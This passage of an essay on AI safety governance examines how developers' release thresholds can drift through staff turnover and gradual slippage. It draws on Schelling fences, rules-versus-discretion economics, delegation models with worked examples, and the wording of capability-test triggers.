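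None of these participants risked anything comparable to a failed launch, and in the experiments with the light nobody had written the norm down. The text of a published threshold stays the same however many people leave, but newcomers can interpret it differently, for example by changing how much help to a novice counts as "meaningful".

### Turnover at AI developers

Safety teams at AI developers have changed a great deal since 2024, and OpenAI's changes are the best known. In 2023 it created a Superalignment team to study how to control AI systems much more capable than people, and promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. After the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups. That October, Miles Brundage left and OpenAI disbanded the AGI Readiness team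 he led, which had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for such systems. In February 2026 it broke up a third team, Mission Alignment, and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, the company's "chief futurist".

The people in charge of applying the published thresholds have also changed. Aleksander Madry, the first head of OpenAI's Preparedness team, moved to other research in July 2024. The company advertised for a new head of preparedness in December 2025 and hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic soon afterwards. At Anthropic, Jared Kaplan took over from Sam McCandlish as Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024. Both are co-founders, so this handover probably changed less than an outside appointment would have.

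Rapid hiring dilutes a group even if nobody leaves. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who spent a year at OpenAI, wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) that the staff had grown from a little over 1,000 to more than 3,000 in that time. By then, he wrote, he was among the longest-serving 30%, which means most of his colleagues had been there for less than a year.

Ownership has changed too. OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 left its non-profit foundation with about 26% of the business, though the foundation kept the power to appoint the board. In February 2026, SpaceX bought xAI, the developer of the Grok models.

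These changes are on record, but their effect on anyone's tolerance for risk is mostly inferred. The best evidence comes from people who explained why they left. Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". This suggests that at least one cautious person left because he was losing the argument. Departures like his could leave decisions to people more willing to take risks. Brundage said he wanted to publish more freely and work independently of the industry. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic until February 2026, wrote of how hard it was to let values govern actions there, but didn't point to a particular decision. People who leave unhappy are also more likely to explain why publicly than people who leave for a better offer.

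The median example applies only to people who have a vote, and most of those who left did not have one. The companies' leaders have the final say on releases, and Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have run OpenAI and Anthropic throughout this period. The departures are more likely to have affected which warnings reach them, and how forcefully. That can matter as much as a vote, as it did at NASA, where the officials with final authority never heard about the engineers' objections.

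People who leave can also take their caution to another company. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of resigning from OpenAI, and John Schulman, who had taken over part of OpenAI's alignment work, followed in August 2024. Scandinaro later moved from Anthropic to OpenAI. Because one company may gain the decision-makers another loses, counting resignations across the industry is a poor way to tell whether its standards have fallen.

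Having different groups judge the same case would give better evidence. A developer could keep the test results from a difficult past release decision and give them to each new group without revealing the original verdict. If later groups kept approving what the first group had refused, the developer would know that the standard it applied in practice had loosened, even if the written threshold was unchanged.

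## Why a fixed line can stop gradual slippage

A developer that discovers its standard has loosened still has to refuse the next small step, and the case for that step will look about as good as the case for the last one. A line fixed in advance can help because the developer can compare each step with the line instead of with the previous step. The best-known explanation is a thought experiment about Gandhi.

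### Gandhi and the pills

In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), the blogger Scott Alexander imagined Gandhi being offered $1 million to take a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to kill. Gandhi would refuse any sum for a pill that turned him into a murderer, but he accepts this one because he would still be a pacifist with 99% of his original pacifism, and he could give the money to charity. He decides that he could safely take five pills, but that below 95% he couldn't be sure of himself.

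But the 95% Gandhi decides whether to take the sixth pill, and he cares a little less about pacifism. Alexander supposes that each version is comfortable with becoming at most five points more murderous. The 95% version therefore goes down to 90%, the 90% version goes down to 85%, and after twenty rounds Gandhi has $100 million and no reluctance to kill. Every version acted on his own values, yet the original Gandhi would have rejected the result at any price.

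He could avoid it by refusing the first pill, but he would give up $5 million that he could have for almost no sacrifice. Alexander's solution is for the original Gandhi to swear to stop at five. If he doesn't trust his own oath, he can hand his most valuable possessions to a friend, who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. The original Gandhi has to make this commitment, because the 95% Gandhi would rather swear an equally sincere oath to stop at 90%.

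Alexander calls such a limit a Schelling fence. A Schelling point is an option people choose without prior agreement because each expects the others to choose it, and it becomes a Schelling fence when people commit to defending it on a slippery slope. He thinks real slopes resemble Gandhi's when changing a rule also changes people's opinions about how the rule should change. In an organisation, a change of staff or an exception that becomes the new baseline can have this effect.

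### One more turn

Gradual slippage can also happen to one person in one evening. Alexander describes playing Civilization, a strategy video game, on a work night and meaning to stop at midnight. At midnight he badly wants another ten minutes, and ten minutes less sleep hardly matters. At 12:10 he reasons the same way, and he is still playing at sunrise. Psychologists call the underlying habit hyperbolic discounting. A short delay makes people value a reward much less, but further delay makes less difference.

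An example with invented figures shows how a fixed line helps. Suppose each ten minutes of playing a game gives 5 points of pleasure and causes 8 points of tiredness the next day, and the player halves the value of anything that isn't immediate. The next ten minutes are worth 5 − 4 = 1 point, so he plays. Any later ten minutes seem worth 2.5 − 4 = −1.5 points, so he sincerely intends to stop afterwards. But if he expects that playing past midnight means playing until 6 a.m., he counts all 36 blocks of ten minutes, which are worth 1 − (35 × 1.5) = −51.5 points, and goes to bed.

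The next ten minutes are just as tempting as before, but he now compares stopping at midnight with playing on with no obvious place to stop, instead of with stopping at 12:10. With these figures, he should stop at midnight if he expects one more block to lead, on average, to more than about seven further minutes of play, even if he isn't sure that he would play until morning.

The psychiatrist George Ainslie had earlier explained self-control similarly, arguing that people resist temptation by treating each choice as a precedent for a whole series of choices. They do this best with a bright line, a boundary they can't cross without knowing it. Someone who has given up alcohol knows at the first sip that they have broken their rule, but someone who has resolved to drink moderately can usually find a reason why a third glass is still moderate. The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole modelled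 such rules formally in *Willpower and Personal Rules* (2004) and found that people's tendency to misremember or explain away their lapses when it suits them limits their self-control. An organisation can partly guard against this by keeping a written record of every exception.

### A fence on the 5% slope

A fixed limit would stop the gradual rise in risk when a group lets each launch carry up to 5% more risk than the one before. Suppose the original risk was 1 in 1,000 per launch, and the group ruled at the start that no launch could carry more than 1.25 times that risk. Four increases of 5% would multiply the risk by 1.05⁴, or about 1.22. A fifth would bring the multiple to 1.05⁵, or about 1.28, so the group would have to refuse it. The risk would stay at about 1 in 823 per launch instead of reaching 1 in 377 by the twentieth increase.

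Over the first twenty launches, the fence lowers the chance of at least one disaster only from about 3.4% to 2.4%. Over the next twenty, it lowers the chance from about 8.8% to 2.4%. Most of the benefit therefore comes late, and the fence may look like a needless restriction in the early years.

The limit has to be set relative to the original risk. If the group allowed itself 25% more risk than "current practice", the limit would rise with every launch. It also has to be one that people can recognise and will defend, but 1.25 times the original risk has no obvious advantage over 1.3 times.

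### Where people stop

The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) studied how people converge on a line in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, by giving them problems in which they had to coordinate without communicating. In one, two players each claimed a share of $100 and got nothing if their claims totalled more than $100. Of 40 people, 36 claimed exactly $50. In another, two commanders had to choose the same boundary on a map to avoid a fight. Most players chose the river, and the 15 who didn't drew 14 different lines. The map also had roads, but there were too many for a player to guess which one the other would choose.

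Schelling called the options people converged on focal points. His samples were small and informal, and they show that people can find the same line, which is easier than holding it under pressure. He relied on argument to show that focal points also help people hold a line. Someone defending a focal point can point out that there is no other obvious place to stop. If an army retreats as far as a river, both sides can expect it to make a stand there, but if it gives up the river too, neither side knows where it will stop. Similarly, a negotiator who has been demanding 60% can retreat to 50% and hold firm, but one who retreats to 49% looks likely to keep sliding.

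Schelling thought this helped explain why armies in the Second World War refrained from using poison gas. Both sides could recognise "no gas" as a limit without discussing it, whereas "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom. Fear of retaliation was another reason to hold back, but it doesn't explain why the limit was no gas rather than a little. He made a similar argument about nuclear weapons. By the late 1950s the smallest ones resembled powerful artillery, and some people concluded that they were just another weapon. Schelling answered that the distinction mattered because both sides expected it to matter, and that a single use would probably destroy that expectation for later wars.

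NASA gave up a clear line when it began to accept some erosion of the shuttle's O-rings. Until then the line had been no erosion, and anyone could see whether a ring was damaged. The new limit was 0.090 inches, and only a calculation gave a reason to set it there rather than at 0.100.

### What makes a line defensible

Schelling concluded that limits people reach without full negotiation must differ from the alternatives in kind, not just in degree. "Outside testers examine every model before release" is such a limit. If a company drops it for one model, nobody can say which models will still get outside tests. "Testing lasts at least six weeks" is weaker, because five or four weeks would be nearly as natural a limit.

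Simple limits are also easier to hold. Schelling pointed out that a car salesman whose lowest price is $2,507.63 is practically asking the customer to knock off the $7.63. People would likewise push to adjust a risk limit of 1.237 times the original.

A breach should be visible to people who would object to it. Lawrence Mulloy waived the space shuttle's launch constraint six times, and his superiors did not know the constraint existed. If he had had to announce each waiver publicly, he would have had to defend the second one as a repeat of the first.

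The reason for the line should be short enough for people to repeat accurately. Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, gives the example of *Smith v. Maryland*, in which the US Supreme Court let police obtain a list of the numbers someone had dialled without needing a warrant. One of the Court's three main reasons was that telephone users know the company records those numbers. More than twenty years later, people cited the case to support officials who wanted to track internet use, but they had largely forgotten that reason, which didn't apply to the internet. Newcomers to a company may similarly know that it once released a model after an ambiguous trial, but not know the special circumstances that justified the release.

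People can also create a focal point by announcing it first. In another of Schelling's games, two players had to pick the same letter to win anything, and one proposed R before the organiser cut off communication. Eight of the nine people who received the proposal chose R, although another letter would have paid them more than twice as much. R was the only safe guess because no other letter had been mentioned. A developer that publishes a threshold early can give an otherwise unremarkable number the same advantage.

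### Vague descriptions and sharp scores

Most capability thresholds are descriptions, such as OpenAI's "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices. In *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, the economists Rizzo and Whitman show how a standard like this can shift through a series of reasonable comparisons. They place cases on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the clearest case for some action and 0 the clearest case against it. Suppose the action is launching a model, and decision-makers treat two cases as alike if they are less than 0.1 apart. Having launched a model at 0.95, they launch one at 0.90 because it is similar to the last, then one at 0.85. Seventeen steps after the first launch, they approve a model at 0.10, which is not similar to the first even though each model was similar to the one before it.

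A fixed test score would stop gradual slippage. Suppose the company won't launch a model if novices using it get at least 80% of the steps in a laboratory plan right. It could launch at 79% but not at 80%, however similar the two results are. But nobody can explain why the limit is 80% and not 82%, and someone whose model scores 81% will certainly ask. A limit described in words, such as not launching a model that would enable novices to make pathogens, is easier to justify because everyone understands the reason for it, but it is harder to tell when a model has crossed it.

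Rizzo and Whitman suggest a way to combine the two, using the example of a law against executing people with intellectual disabilities. An IQ of 70 or below could create a legal presumption of disability, which a prosecutor would have to disprove. The prosecutor couldn't do this just by pointing out that 70 is hardly different from 71, because that isn't evidence that the defendant is not disabled. Similarly, a score of 80% could create a presumption that a model gives novices meaningful help, and the team that wants to launch it would have to show otherwise. Thiokol's engineers faced the opposite burden on the night before the Challenger launch, when they had to show that the launch was unsafe. However, each successful rebuttal of a presumption can become a precedent for a slightly weaker one.

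Some descriptions set a clear limit by themselves. Google's line for automated research refers to a model that can "fully automate" a team's work, and full automation, unlike "significant help", is a natural end point. But serious danger might begin well before full automation, so the line that is easiest to defend may come later than is safest.

### Lines that several people defend

A fence can also unite people who disagree. Alexander imagines a country with 51 small religions, each with 1% of the population, and a hostile atheist 49%. When the government proposes to ban the Taoists, the Zoroastrians don't object, because they dislike Taoists. They don't object to bans on the Sikhs or the Jains either. After these three bans, the remaining religions make up 48% of the population, so the atheists can outvote them and ban the Zoroastrians next.

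The religious groups would have done better to defend one another from the start. Millions of people with different opinions can't negotiate such a pact in detail, but they can all adopt the rule "nobody's religion gets banned" without meeting. If the rule were that only bad religions get banned, they would have to agree on which ones are bad.

A company's safety standards may depend on a similar alliance. The head of security might think the limit on biological help is too strict but still defend it, because a product team that gets a waiver from that limit may ask for one on security next. If every specialist defends only their own threshold, each will face the product team alone. The alliance is fragile if the thresholds differ so much that people don't see a breach of one as a threat to the others.

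### When a slope is really slippery

Volokh, a law professor, defines a slippery slope as any case in which a decision you might find appealing makes it materially more likely that others will later make one you oppose. Slippery-slope arguments have a poor reputation, partly because it is often easy to draw a line between the first step and the feared one, but Volokh replies that the danger depends on whether other people will draw it there. Slippery slopes would be rare if everyone were fully rational, had unlimited time and had suitably consistent preferences, because a policy that was unpopular before the first step would still be unpopular after it.

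Decision-makers have little time to consider small changes and often let them pass. They also favour whatever looks like the middle option. In one experiment Volokh describes, people were evenly split between a cheap camera and a mid-range one, but when an expensive model was added, they chose the mid-range camera over the cheap one by more than two and a half to one. Relaxing a safety standard could similarly make the next relaxation look like a compromise between the new standard and something more extreme.

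The first step can also change which side has a majority. In Volokh's hypothetical, costly safety classes reduce the share of voters who own guns from 50% to 40%. Opposition to a total handgun ban then falls from 52.5% to 47%, although owners and non-owners each hold the same views as before.

Rizzo and Whitman answer the related objection that people can simply refuse the bad step when they reach it. They point out that by then the first decision may have changed the benefits and drawbacks, and somebody else may be deciding. They think slippery slopes are more likely when decision-makers disagree about what a rule is for, its terms are vague, the facts are hard to establish and the field has few shared assumptions. Decisions about AI models meet all these conditions to some degree. Researchers disagree about which harms matter most, words like "meaningful" have no fixed boundary, and even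 a careful trial can leave experts divided.

Many first steps do not lead to further ones, however. Alexander notes that parts of Europe have banned Holocaust denial for years without going on to ban unpopular opinions in general, and suggests that such exceptions have themselves become Schelling points. Anyone who opposes a small relaxation because it might lead to larger ones should therefore be able to explain how it would do so.

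### Objections to fences

One objection to a fixed line is that its exact position is arbitrary. Rizzo and Whitman accept this about the voting age, which can exclude a well-informed student who turns 18 just after an election. Any nearby age would be as arbitrary, and judging every young person individually could gradually weaken the standard. But they concede that an arbitrary line is harder to enforce with conviction, and that people who can't win an exception may campaign to move the line instead. A developer can reduce this problem by choosing a natural break, if it can find one.

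Another objection is that an exception may be the better choice in a particular case. A fence will sometimes delay a harmless model, and its defenders have to accept such delays. *Schelling Fences versus Marginal Thinking* (2019), a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends fences for values that are hard to measure or slow to give feedback, and for commitments to other people. It recommends weighing each case when circumstances change quickly, when the limit applies to a measured result, or when the rule is for an organisation. AI safety thresholds fit both lists, because their benefits are hard to measure, but the technology changes fast and developers often rely on test scores.

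According to the post, a fence works as a commitment to oneself, but a rule for other people needs formal structures. That is a good reason for a developer to add a stated consequence and an enforcer, but not to do without a line. One reader commented that people should work out their new rule before they break the old one. A team that wants to launch a model at 1.28 times the original risk would then have to propose a new limit first and explain why it would hold.

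A fixed line can also preserve a mistake. In another comment on the post, a reader objected that such rules protect the position people's current values favour, and burden anyone whose values later change. Rizzo and Whitman answer a similar complaint by arguing that the first step may itself have caused the change in values. Gandhi at 95% approves of going down to 90%, but the pills caused that approval. This doesn't justify keeping a threshold that new evidence has shown to be wrong. One way to tell a justified change from drift is to ask whether the evidence would have persuaded the people who set the line. A better biology trial might have persuaded them, but news that a rival is about to launch would not have persuaded people who had deliberately left rivals out of the rule.

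Finally, it may be safer not to take the first step. Zero is often the most conspicuous point on a slope, as in "no gas" or "no erosion", and Gandhi could refuse all the pills. Whether he should depends on how likely he thinks his fence is to hold. Let *b* be the benefit of taking five pills and stopping, *L* the loss from sliding all the way, and *p* the chance that the fence holds. Taking the first pill is worthwhile only if *pb* > (1 − *p*)*L*, or equivalently *p* > *L*/(*L* + *b*). If the loss is four times the benefit, he needs to be more than 80% sure that the fence will hold, and if it is a hundred times the benefit, he needs to be more than 99% sure.

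Volokh recommends presuming against even small changes where a slide would be serious, unless the benefit is large. But he also warns that fear of a slippery slope can block changes nearly everyone would welcome, and he thinks firm limits further down the slope can make people more willing to allow those changes. For example, a safety researcher who trusts the company's threshold for dangerous models has less reason to oppose the release of a modest model.

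## When a fixed limit does better than fresh judgement

A fixed limit can do better than fresh judgement even if nobody's standards slip and every later decision is sensible at the time. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, explained why with the example of a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody built houses there, but once the houses exist, its best choice is to protect them with dams and levees, even at great expense. People can foresee this, so they build, and the government pays for the levees.

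Economists call this problem time inconsistency. The plan that is best in advance is not the one a later decision-maker will want to carry out, even if that person shares the planner's aims and thinks carefully about the future. Kydland and Prescott wrote that the reason to deny policymakers discretion is "not that they are stupid or evil". Someone who picks the best action for the current situation ignores how the expectation of that choice has already affected other people's behaviour. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, found it surprising that the problem arises even in a society of identical households.

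An AI developer can face the same problem with its own staff. Suppose it values a launch with working filters at 10 points, a launch without them at 6, and a delay to add them at 4. The product team would rather not build filters, and it expects that if they are missing on launch day, the company will launch anyway, because 6 points is better than 4. So the team doesn't build them. If the company had committed in advance to delaying any launch without filters, the team would have built them on time and the company would have got 10 points.

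This argument applies only when the outcome depends on what people expect. How much a model helps a novice make a pathogen doesn't depend on anyone's expectations about the company. Fixed limits on dangers like that need a different justification, usually that the people deciding later will be too willing to go ahead.

### Knowledge against bias

The people deciding on a release have test results that the people who set the threshold could not have seen. But they may also be more willing to release than the people who set the threshold would have been on the same evidence. Economists study this trade-off as a problem of delegation. Bengt Holmström introduced it in 1977, and Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano solved a standard version in 1991. Alonso and Matouschek (2004) extended the solution to many other cases in *Relational Delegation*.

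Suppose a scale from 0 to 1 describes how widely a company releases a model, from keeping it in the laboratory (0) to giving it to everyone without restrictions (1). The right point for a particular model is θ, which is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale. Only the deciding group learns θ, and it prefers θ + *b*, where *b* is its bias. The founders, who write the rule, have a loss of (*y* − θ)² if the group chooses *y*. They can't pay or fine the group, but they can restrict which values of *y* it may choose.

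If the founders allow full discretion, the group always goes too far by *b*, and the loss is *b*². If they ignore the group's knowledge and fix one action, the best choice is 0.5, with an average loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. The best rule lets the group choose any action up to a cap, *c*. The group then chooses θ + *b* when that is below *c*, and *c* otherwise.

The founders should set the cap at the average right action among the cases where it binds. Those cases run from θ = *c* − *b* to θ = 1, so their average is (*c* − *b* + 1)/2. Setting this equal to *c* gives *c* = 1 − *b*. With this cap, the loss is *b*² in the share 1 − 2*b* of cases where it does not bind, and the cases where it binds add 2*b*³/3, for a total of *b*² − 4*b*³/3.

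| Bias (*b*) | Best cap | Loss with the cap | Loss with full discretion | Loss with one fixed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0023 | 0.0025 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.029 | 0.040 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.054 | 0.090 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

A cap hardly matters for a group with a bias of 0.05. At 0.3, ignoring the group would be better than giving it full discretion, but giving it discretion under a cap still makes use of what it knows. At 0.5, the group would always choose the cap, so its discretion has no value.

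Even the best cap sometimes leads to the wrong decision. With a bias of 0.2, it binds whenever θ is above 0.6, which is 40% of the time. In half of those cases the group still releases the model too widely, and in the other half the cap prevents a wider release that would have been justified. The founders should therefore expect a well-placed cap to be unnecessarily restrictive in one decision out of five, and that error rate doesn't show that they set it at the wrong level.

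### What the assumptions mean for a release

Squared error counts releasing too widely and too narrowly as equally bad. This is a poor assumption if one mistake could kill thousands of people and the other would delay a product. If going too far is *k* times as bad as falling short by the same amount, the best cap falls from 1 − *b* to 1 − *b*√*k*. With a bias of 0.2, the cap is 0.6 if overshooting is four times as bad and 0.4 if it is nine times as bad. At sixteen times, the cap is 0.2, which leaves the group no real freedom.

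The analysis also assumes that every value of θ is equally likely. If most models deserve only a narrow release, giving the group any freedom may be a mistake. Alonso and Matouschek considered a case in which the probability of θ falls exponentially as θ rises. A cap remains the best rule if the probability falls slowly. But with a bias of 0.2, the founders should fix a single action if the probability falls by a factor of about 2.7 or more for every 0.2 increase in θ. For small biases, a cap is best under almost all common distributions. Their *Optimal delegation* (2008) similarly found that a continuous range of permitted actions is best when the two sides' preferences are close enough.

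The model also assumes that the group knows θ exactly, whereas real groups have to run tests and may still be unsure. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2024) studies a decider who must work to learn the truth. Discretion has a second benefit here, because people with little control over a decision have little reason to investigate it. If the bias is small, the founders should keep the cap but also forbid the actions around the one the group would choose without any evidence, so that a group that skips its tests has only unattractive options. For a developer, this could mean allowing either a small trial with trusted users or a fully tested general release, but nothing in between.

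The group may also be able to change θ, for example by building better filters that make a wider release safe. A rule that reduces the reward for building them could therefore do harm. *Delegation with Endogenous States*, by Gerardi, Maestri and Monzon, models a decider whose effort affects the state of the world.

The founders may not know how biased later groups will be, especially if the membership keeps changing. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* shows that they should set the same cap for everyone if their losses grow steeply enough with the size of a mistake. Turnover can itself justify tighter limits. In a model by Dovis, Kirpalani and Sublet, factions with different preferences take turns in power, so policy varies with who is in charge as well as with the facts. Society should therefore set both a floor and a cap, and weigh the value of flexibility against both this variation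 and the decision-makers' bias. But Laussel and Long (2019) found that greater uncertainty about the state of the world widens the range a constitution should allow. AI developers have unstable membership, which favours tighter limits, and a fast-changing technology, which favours wider ones.

Finally, the founders have to keep their own commitments. Suppose a board knows that the group's bias is 0.2, and the group proposes a release of 0.5. The board can infer that the right answer is 0.3 and will be tempted to impose it. If it does, the group will ask for more next time and its proposals will become less informative. Alonso and Matouschek found that founders who can't resist this temptation should offer a short menu of options instead of a continuous range. They expected such menus to be more common in firms where top managers change often.

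### Commitment against flexibility

A person can face the same trade-off alone. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) models someone who plans their savings knowing that they will later learn how much they need to spend, but will also be tempted to spend too much. Let θ now stand for the value of spending today. The later self gives the future only a fraction β of the weight it deserves, and so behaves as if today's spending were worth θ/β.

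Suppose θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2, and β is 0.8. A later self with a θ of 1.7 spends as if θ were 2.125, which is more than even the highest possible θ would justify. The earlier self loses nothing useful by ruling out that much spending. The best limit is stricter, and binds whenever θ is above 1.33, which happens a third of the time. If β is only 0.6, the best limit binds whenever θ is above 0.86, or 57% of the time.

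Amador and colleagues proved that the best arrangement always includes a minimum level of savings, as long as θ has an upper limit. If high values of θ don't become rare too quickly, no other rule is needed. Otherwise, it can help to forbid some of the middle options too. They apply the result to governments that know the value of public services but like spending too much, where the equivalent rule is a spending cap. *Delegated Contracting* (Thereze and Vaidya, 2025) finds similarly that an organisation buying through an overgenerous agency does best to give it full flexibility below a cap on expected spending.

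Founders can use the same reasoning to decide what to forbid first. They can start with releases that a future group might want but that no evidence could justify, such as launching a model without protection against misuse when it is known to help novices make pathogens. Forbidding these would never block a justified release. It is harder to decide whether to forbid releases that good evidence might justify but that a biased group would want even without it.

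A group has to trade commitment against flexibility only because outsiders can't check the reasons for its later decisions. If they could, the group could specify in advance what to do in every case. This supports if-then commitments, because a threshold can depend on anything outsiders can check, such as a score on an agreed test. The group then needs a fixed limit only for evidence it has to interpret itself.

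### A rule that can be overridden at a cost

A published threshold binds a company mostly by attaching a penalty to a breach. The company can still release the model, so it hasn't committed itself under the definition that Verbeek (2007) attributes to the political theorist Jon Elster, which is acting now so as to have fewer options later. But in *Ulysses Revisited* (2009, first published 2000), the first part of his book *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster also lists penalising an option and delaying its availability as ways to bind oneself. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992) observe in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* that breaking a stronger commitment carries a heavier penalty, which is a key reason policymakers avoid such commitments.

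No rule can cover every situation, as Halac and Yared point out about limits on government spending. The economist Susanne Lohmann (1992) proposed a solution for central banks in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*. A policymaker appoints a central banker who is especially averse to inflation, which keeps inflation down. But such a banker responds badly to economic shocks, so the policymaker keeps the power to dismiss the banker. Dismissal would also harm the policymaker, so it is worthwhile only in an extreme shock. The threat is then credible, and the banker gives way.

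The release example shows how much such a power can matter. Suppose the group has a bias of 0.2 and a cap of 0.8, but in one case in a hundred the right action is 2, far outside the range the founders imagined. Perhaps the model could help stop an epidemic. Keeping to the cap in that case causes a loss of 1.44, which raises the average loss to about 0.043. Full discretion gives an average loss of 0.040, so one unforeseen emergency in a hundred decisions is enough to cancel the cap's benefit.

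Suppose the group can exceed the cap if it accepts a penalty of 0.2. It obeys the cap in ordinary cases, where it would never gain more than 0.16 by exceeding it, but overrides it in the emergency, where it gains 1.96. The average loss falls to about 0.031, even if the penalty counts as a loss to the founders as well. If the penalty were only 0.05, the group would override the cap in about 18% of ordinary cases. The penalty therefore has to be more than an ordinary launch is worth to the group, but less than what is at stake in a real emergency. It also has to fall on the people who decide. A fine that shareholders pay may not deter an executive whose bonus depends on the launch.

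### The right to bind successors

Even a threshold that improves decisions on average may be unfair to the people who inherit it. The usual example of self-binding is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens' song without steering towards them. He told the crew to ignore him if he begged for release. In *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay that shares its title with Elster's book, Pelc (2026) asks how the sailors know whether to trust the Ulysses who gave the order or the one who begs for release.

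Ulysses's sailors have good reason to trust his earlier orders over his later ones, because they know that the Sirens' song causes the later ones. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a harder case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian in the nineteenth century expects to inherit large estates and wants to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks her to. In middle age he asks. Nothing like the song has impaired his judgement, and he may have learned something about life. His wife has to decide whether the older man can release her from a promise she made to the younger one.

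People who make a company's later decisions may have even more reason to object, because they are often different people from those who set the limit. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), Elster argued that people who know they are weak-willed can rationally bind themselves, and he extended the idea to constitutions. But in *Ulysses Unbound* he conceded that constitutions often bind other people. The thesis *Ulysses Rebound* calls this the "binding-others problem". In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988), Holmes asked why a framework ratified two centuries ago should have so much power over people today.

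Later groups have a good case for deciding for themselves. They know more about the technology, and they have seen which of the founders' fears came true. The founders may have had biases too, such as wanting to look responsible before they had a product to sell. A newcomer with a higher risk tolerance may also be right about a model's value to patients or scientists, and the founders' view isn't correct just because they wrote it down first.

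Holmes argued, according to reading notes on *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, that an inherited constitution can protect the procedures people need in order to deliberate. In a company, this argument supports a rule that outside testers must report before a launch more strongly than a rule that determines whether the launch goes ahead. Kydland and Prescott suggested letting Congress change the rules of economic policy, with each change taking effect only after two years. With a similar delay, later decision-makers at a company could still change its standard, but not for the launch they were considering at the time.

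A release also differs from the Russian's estate because he was giving away his own future property, whereas most of the people a dangerous model could harm are neither the founders nor their successors. A threshold that protects these people can rest on the public's claim not to be exposed to the risk, rather than on the founders' authority over their successors. That claim is equally strong whoever is in charge.

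### When theory favours a threshold

These arguments favour a threshold most when the deciders' bias is large and its direction is known. For AI developers the direction is fairly clear, because revenue and competition push towards release. A group that has just been through an accident, however, might be biased against release and need a floor instead. A threshold is also more useful if overshooting is much worse than delay, and if outsiders can't check the group's reasons.

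The founders must also be able to put the limit in roughly the right place. In the uniform model with squared error and a moderate bias *b*, a cap below 1 − 2*b* is worse than no cap. With a bias of 0.2, the best cap is 0.8 and any cap below 0.6 is harmful; with a bias of 0.05, those figures rise to 0.95 and 0.9. The less biased the deciders are, the more precisely the founders have to place the limit for it to be worth having. This is difficult when the founders may not foresee what models will be able to do, which strengthens the case for allowing the limit to be overridden but making that difficult.

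Much therefore depends on the size of *b*. A developer could estimate it by having qualified people with no stake in the launches rejudge past releases, as suggested earlier to test for drift.

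## Deciding whether a threshold has been crossed

A company can loosen a threshold without changing its wording by changing the test. Suppose the developer with the ambiguous biology trial has promised not to launch a model that gives novices meaningful help with a pathogen. For the next model, it could recruit fewer novices, give them less time, or count only a complete laboratory plan as a success. Each change might save money or time, but each makes the trial less likely to find a problem. Comparing the threshold's wording in this year's policy with last year's would not reveal these changes.

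### Three triggers

How a weak test affects the decision depends on the trigger. Suppose the company defines meaningful help as an increase of 20 percentage points in the share of novices who produce a workable plan. It gives 60 novices the model and another 60 only a search engine. Eighteen (30%) succeed with the model and 12 (20%) without it, so the model seems to add 10 points. With groups this small, the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the result, runs from −5 to 25 points.

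The interval includes values above 20 points, so the model has reached the threshold if the trigger is "cannot be ruled out". It has not if the trigger is "has the capability", because that would require the whole interval to be above 20. The company could also set a lower warning level, such as an estimate of 5 points, at which it would run a larger trial and start work on filters.

A threshold worded as "has the capability" puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to stop the launch, which increases the risk of releasing a dangerous model. It also gives a team that wants to launch an incentive to keep the trial small. If a model really added 25 points, the company would need about 630 novices in each group before a typical result demonstrated an effect above 20 points.

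"Cannot be ruled out" puts the burden of proof on the people who want to launch. This standard will delay some harmless models, but it gives the launch team a reason to test well. If the true effect were 10 points, a typical trial with a little over 140 novices in each group would rule out an effect of 20 points. But no trial can rule anything out with certainty, so the company also has to fix the confidence level it requires. A 75% confidence interval for the original trial runs from about 1 to 19 points. If the company quietly accepted 75% confidence instead of 95%, it could launch the model without changing the threshold.

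A warning level mostly produces false alarms, which take little effort to handle if the response is only a closer look. The warning level fails if models improve so fast that a model is below it at one test and over the actual threshold by the next. A group that sees many warnings and no harm may also come to treat them as routine, as NASA did with eroded O-rings.

### What clinical trials fix in advance

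Medical researchers have long had to deal with the temptation to keep checking until the answer suits them. They can't simply ignore a trial's results until the end, because they might be giving half the patients an inferior treatment. But every look at the data is another chance to be misled. If a drug does nothing, a single 5% test has a 5% chance of wrongly finding an effect. If researchers look five times at equal intervals and stop as soon as a result passes the 5% test, the chance rises to about 14%. (It would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, if the looks were independent, but each one includes all the earlier data.)

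Statisticians solve this by fixing stopping boundaries before the trial starts. The boundary that Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed in 1979 is very strict early on and close to an ordinary test at the end. The trial stops early only if the running total of one group's lead over the other reaches a size that is the same at every look. After a fifth of the data is in, the average lead per patient therefore has to be five times as large as it would at the end.

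Researchers usually express the boundary as a z-score, which is the observed difference divided by its standard error. At look *k* of *K*, the z-score must exceed *C*√(*K*/*k*), where *C* is chosen to keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%. For five looks, *C* is about 2.04.

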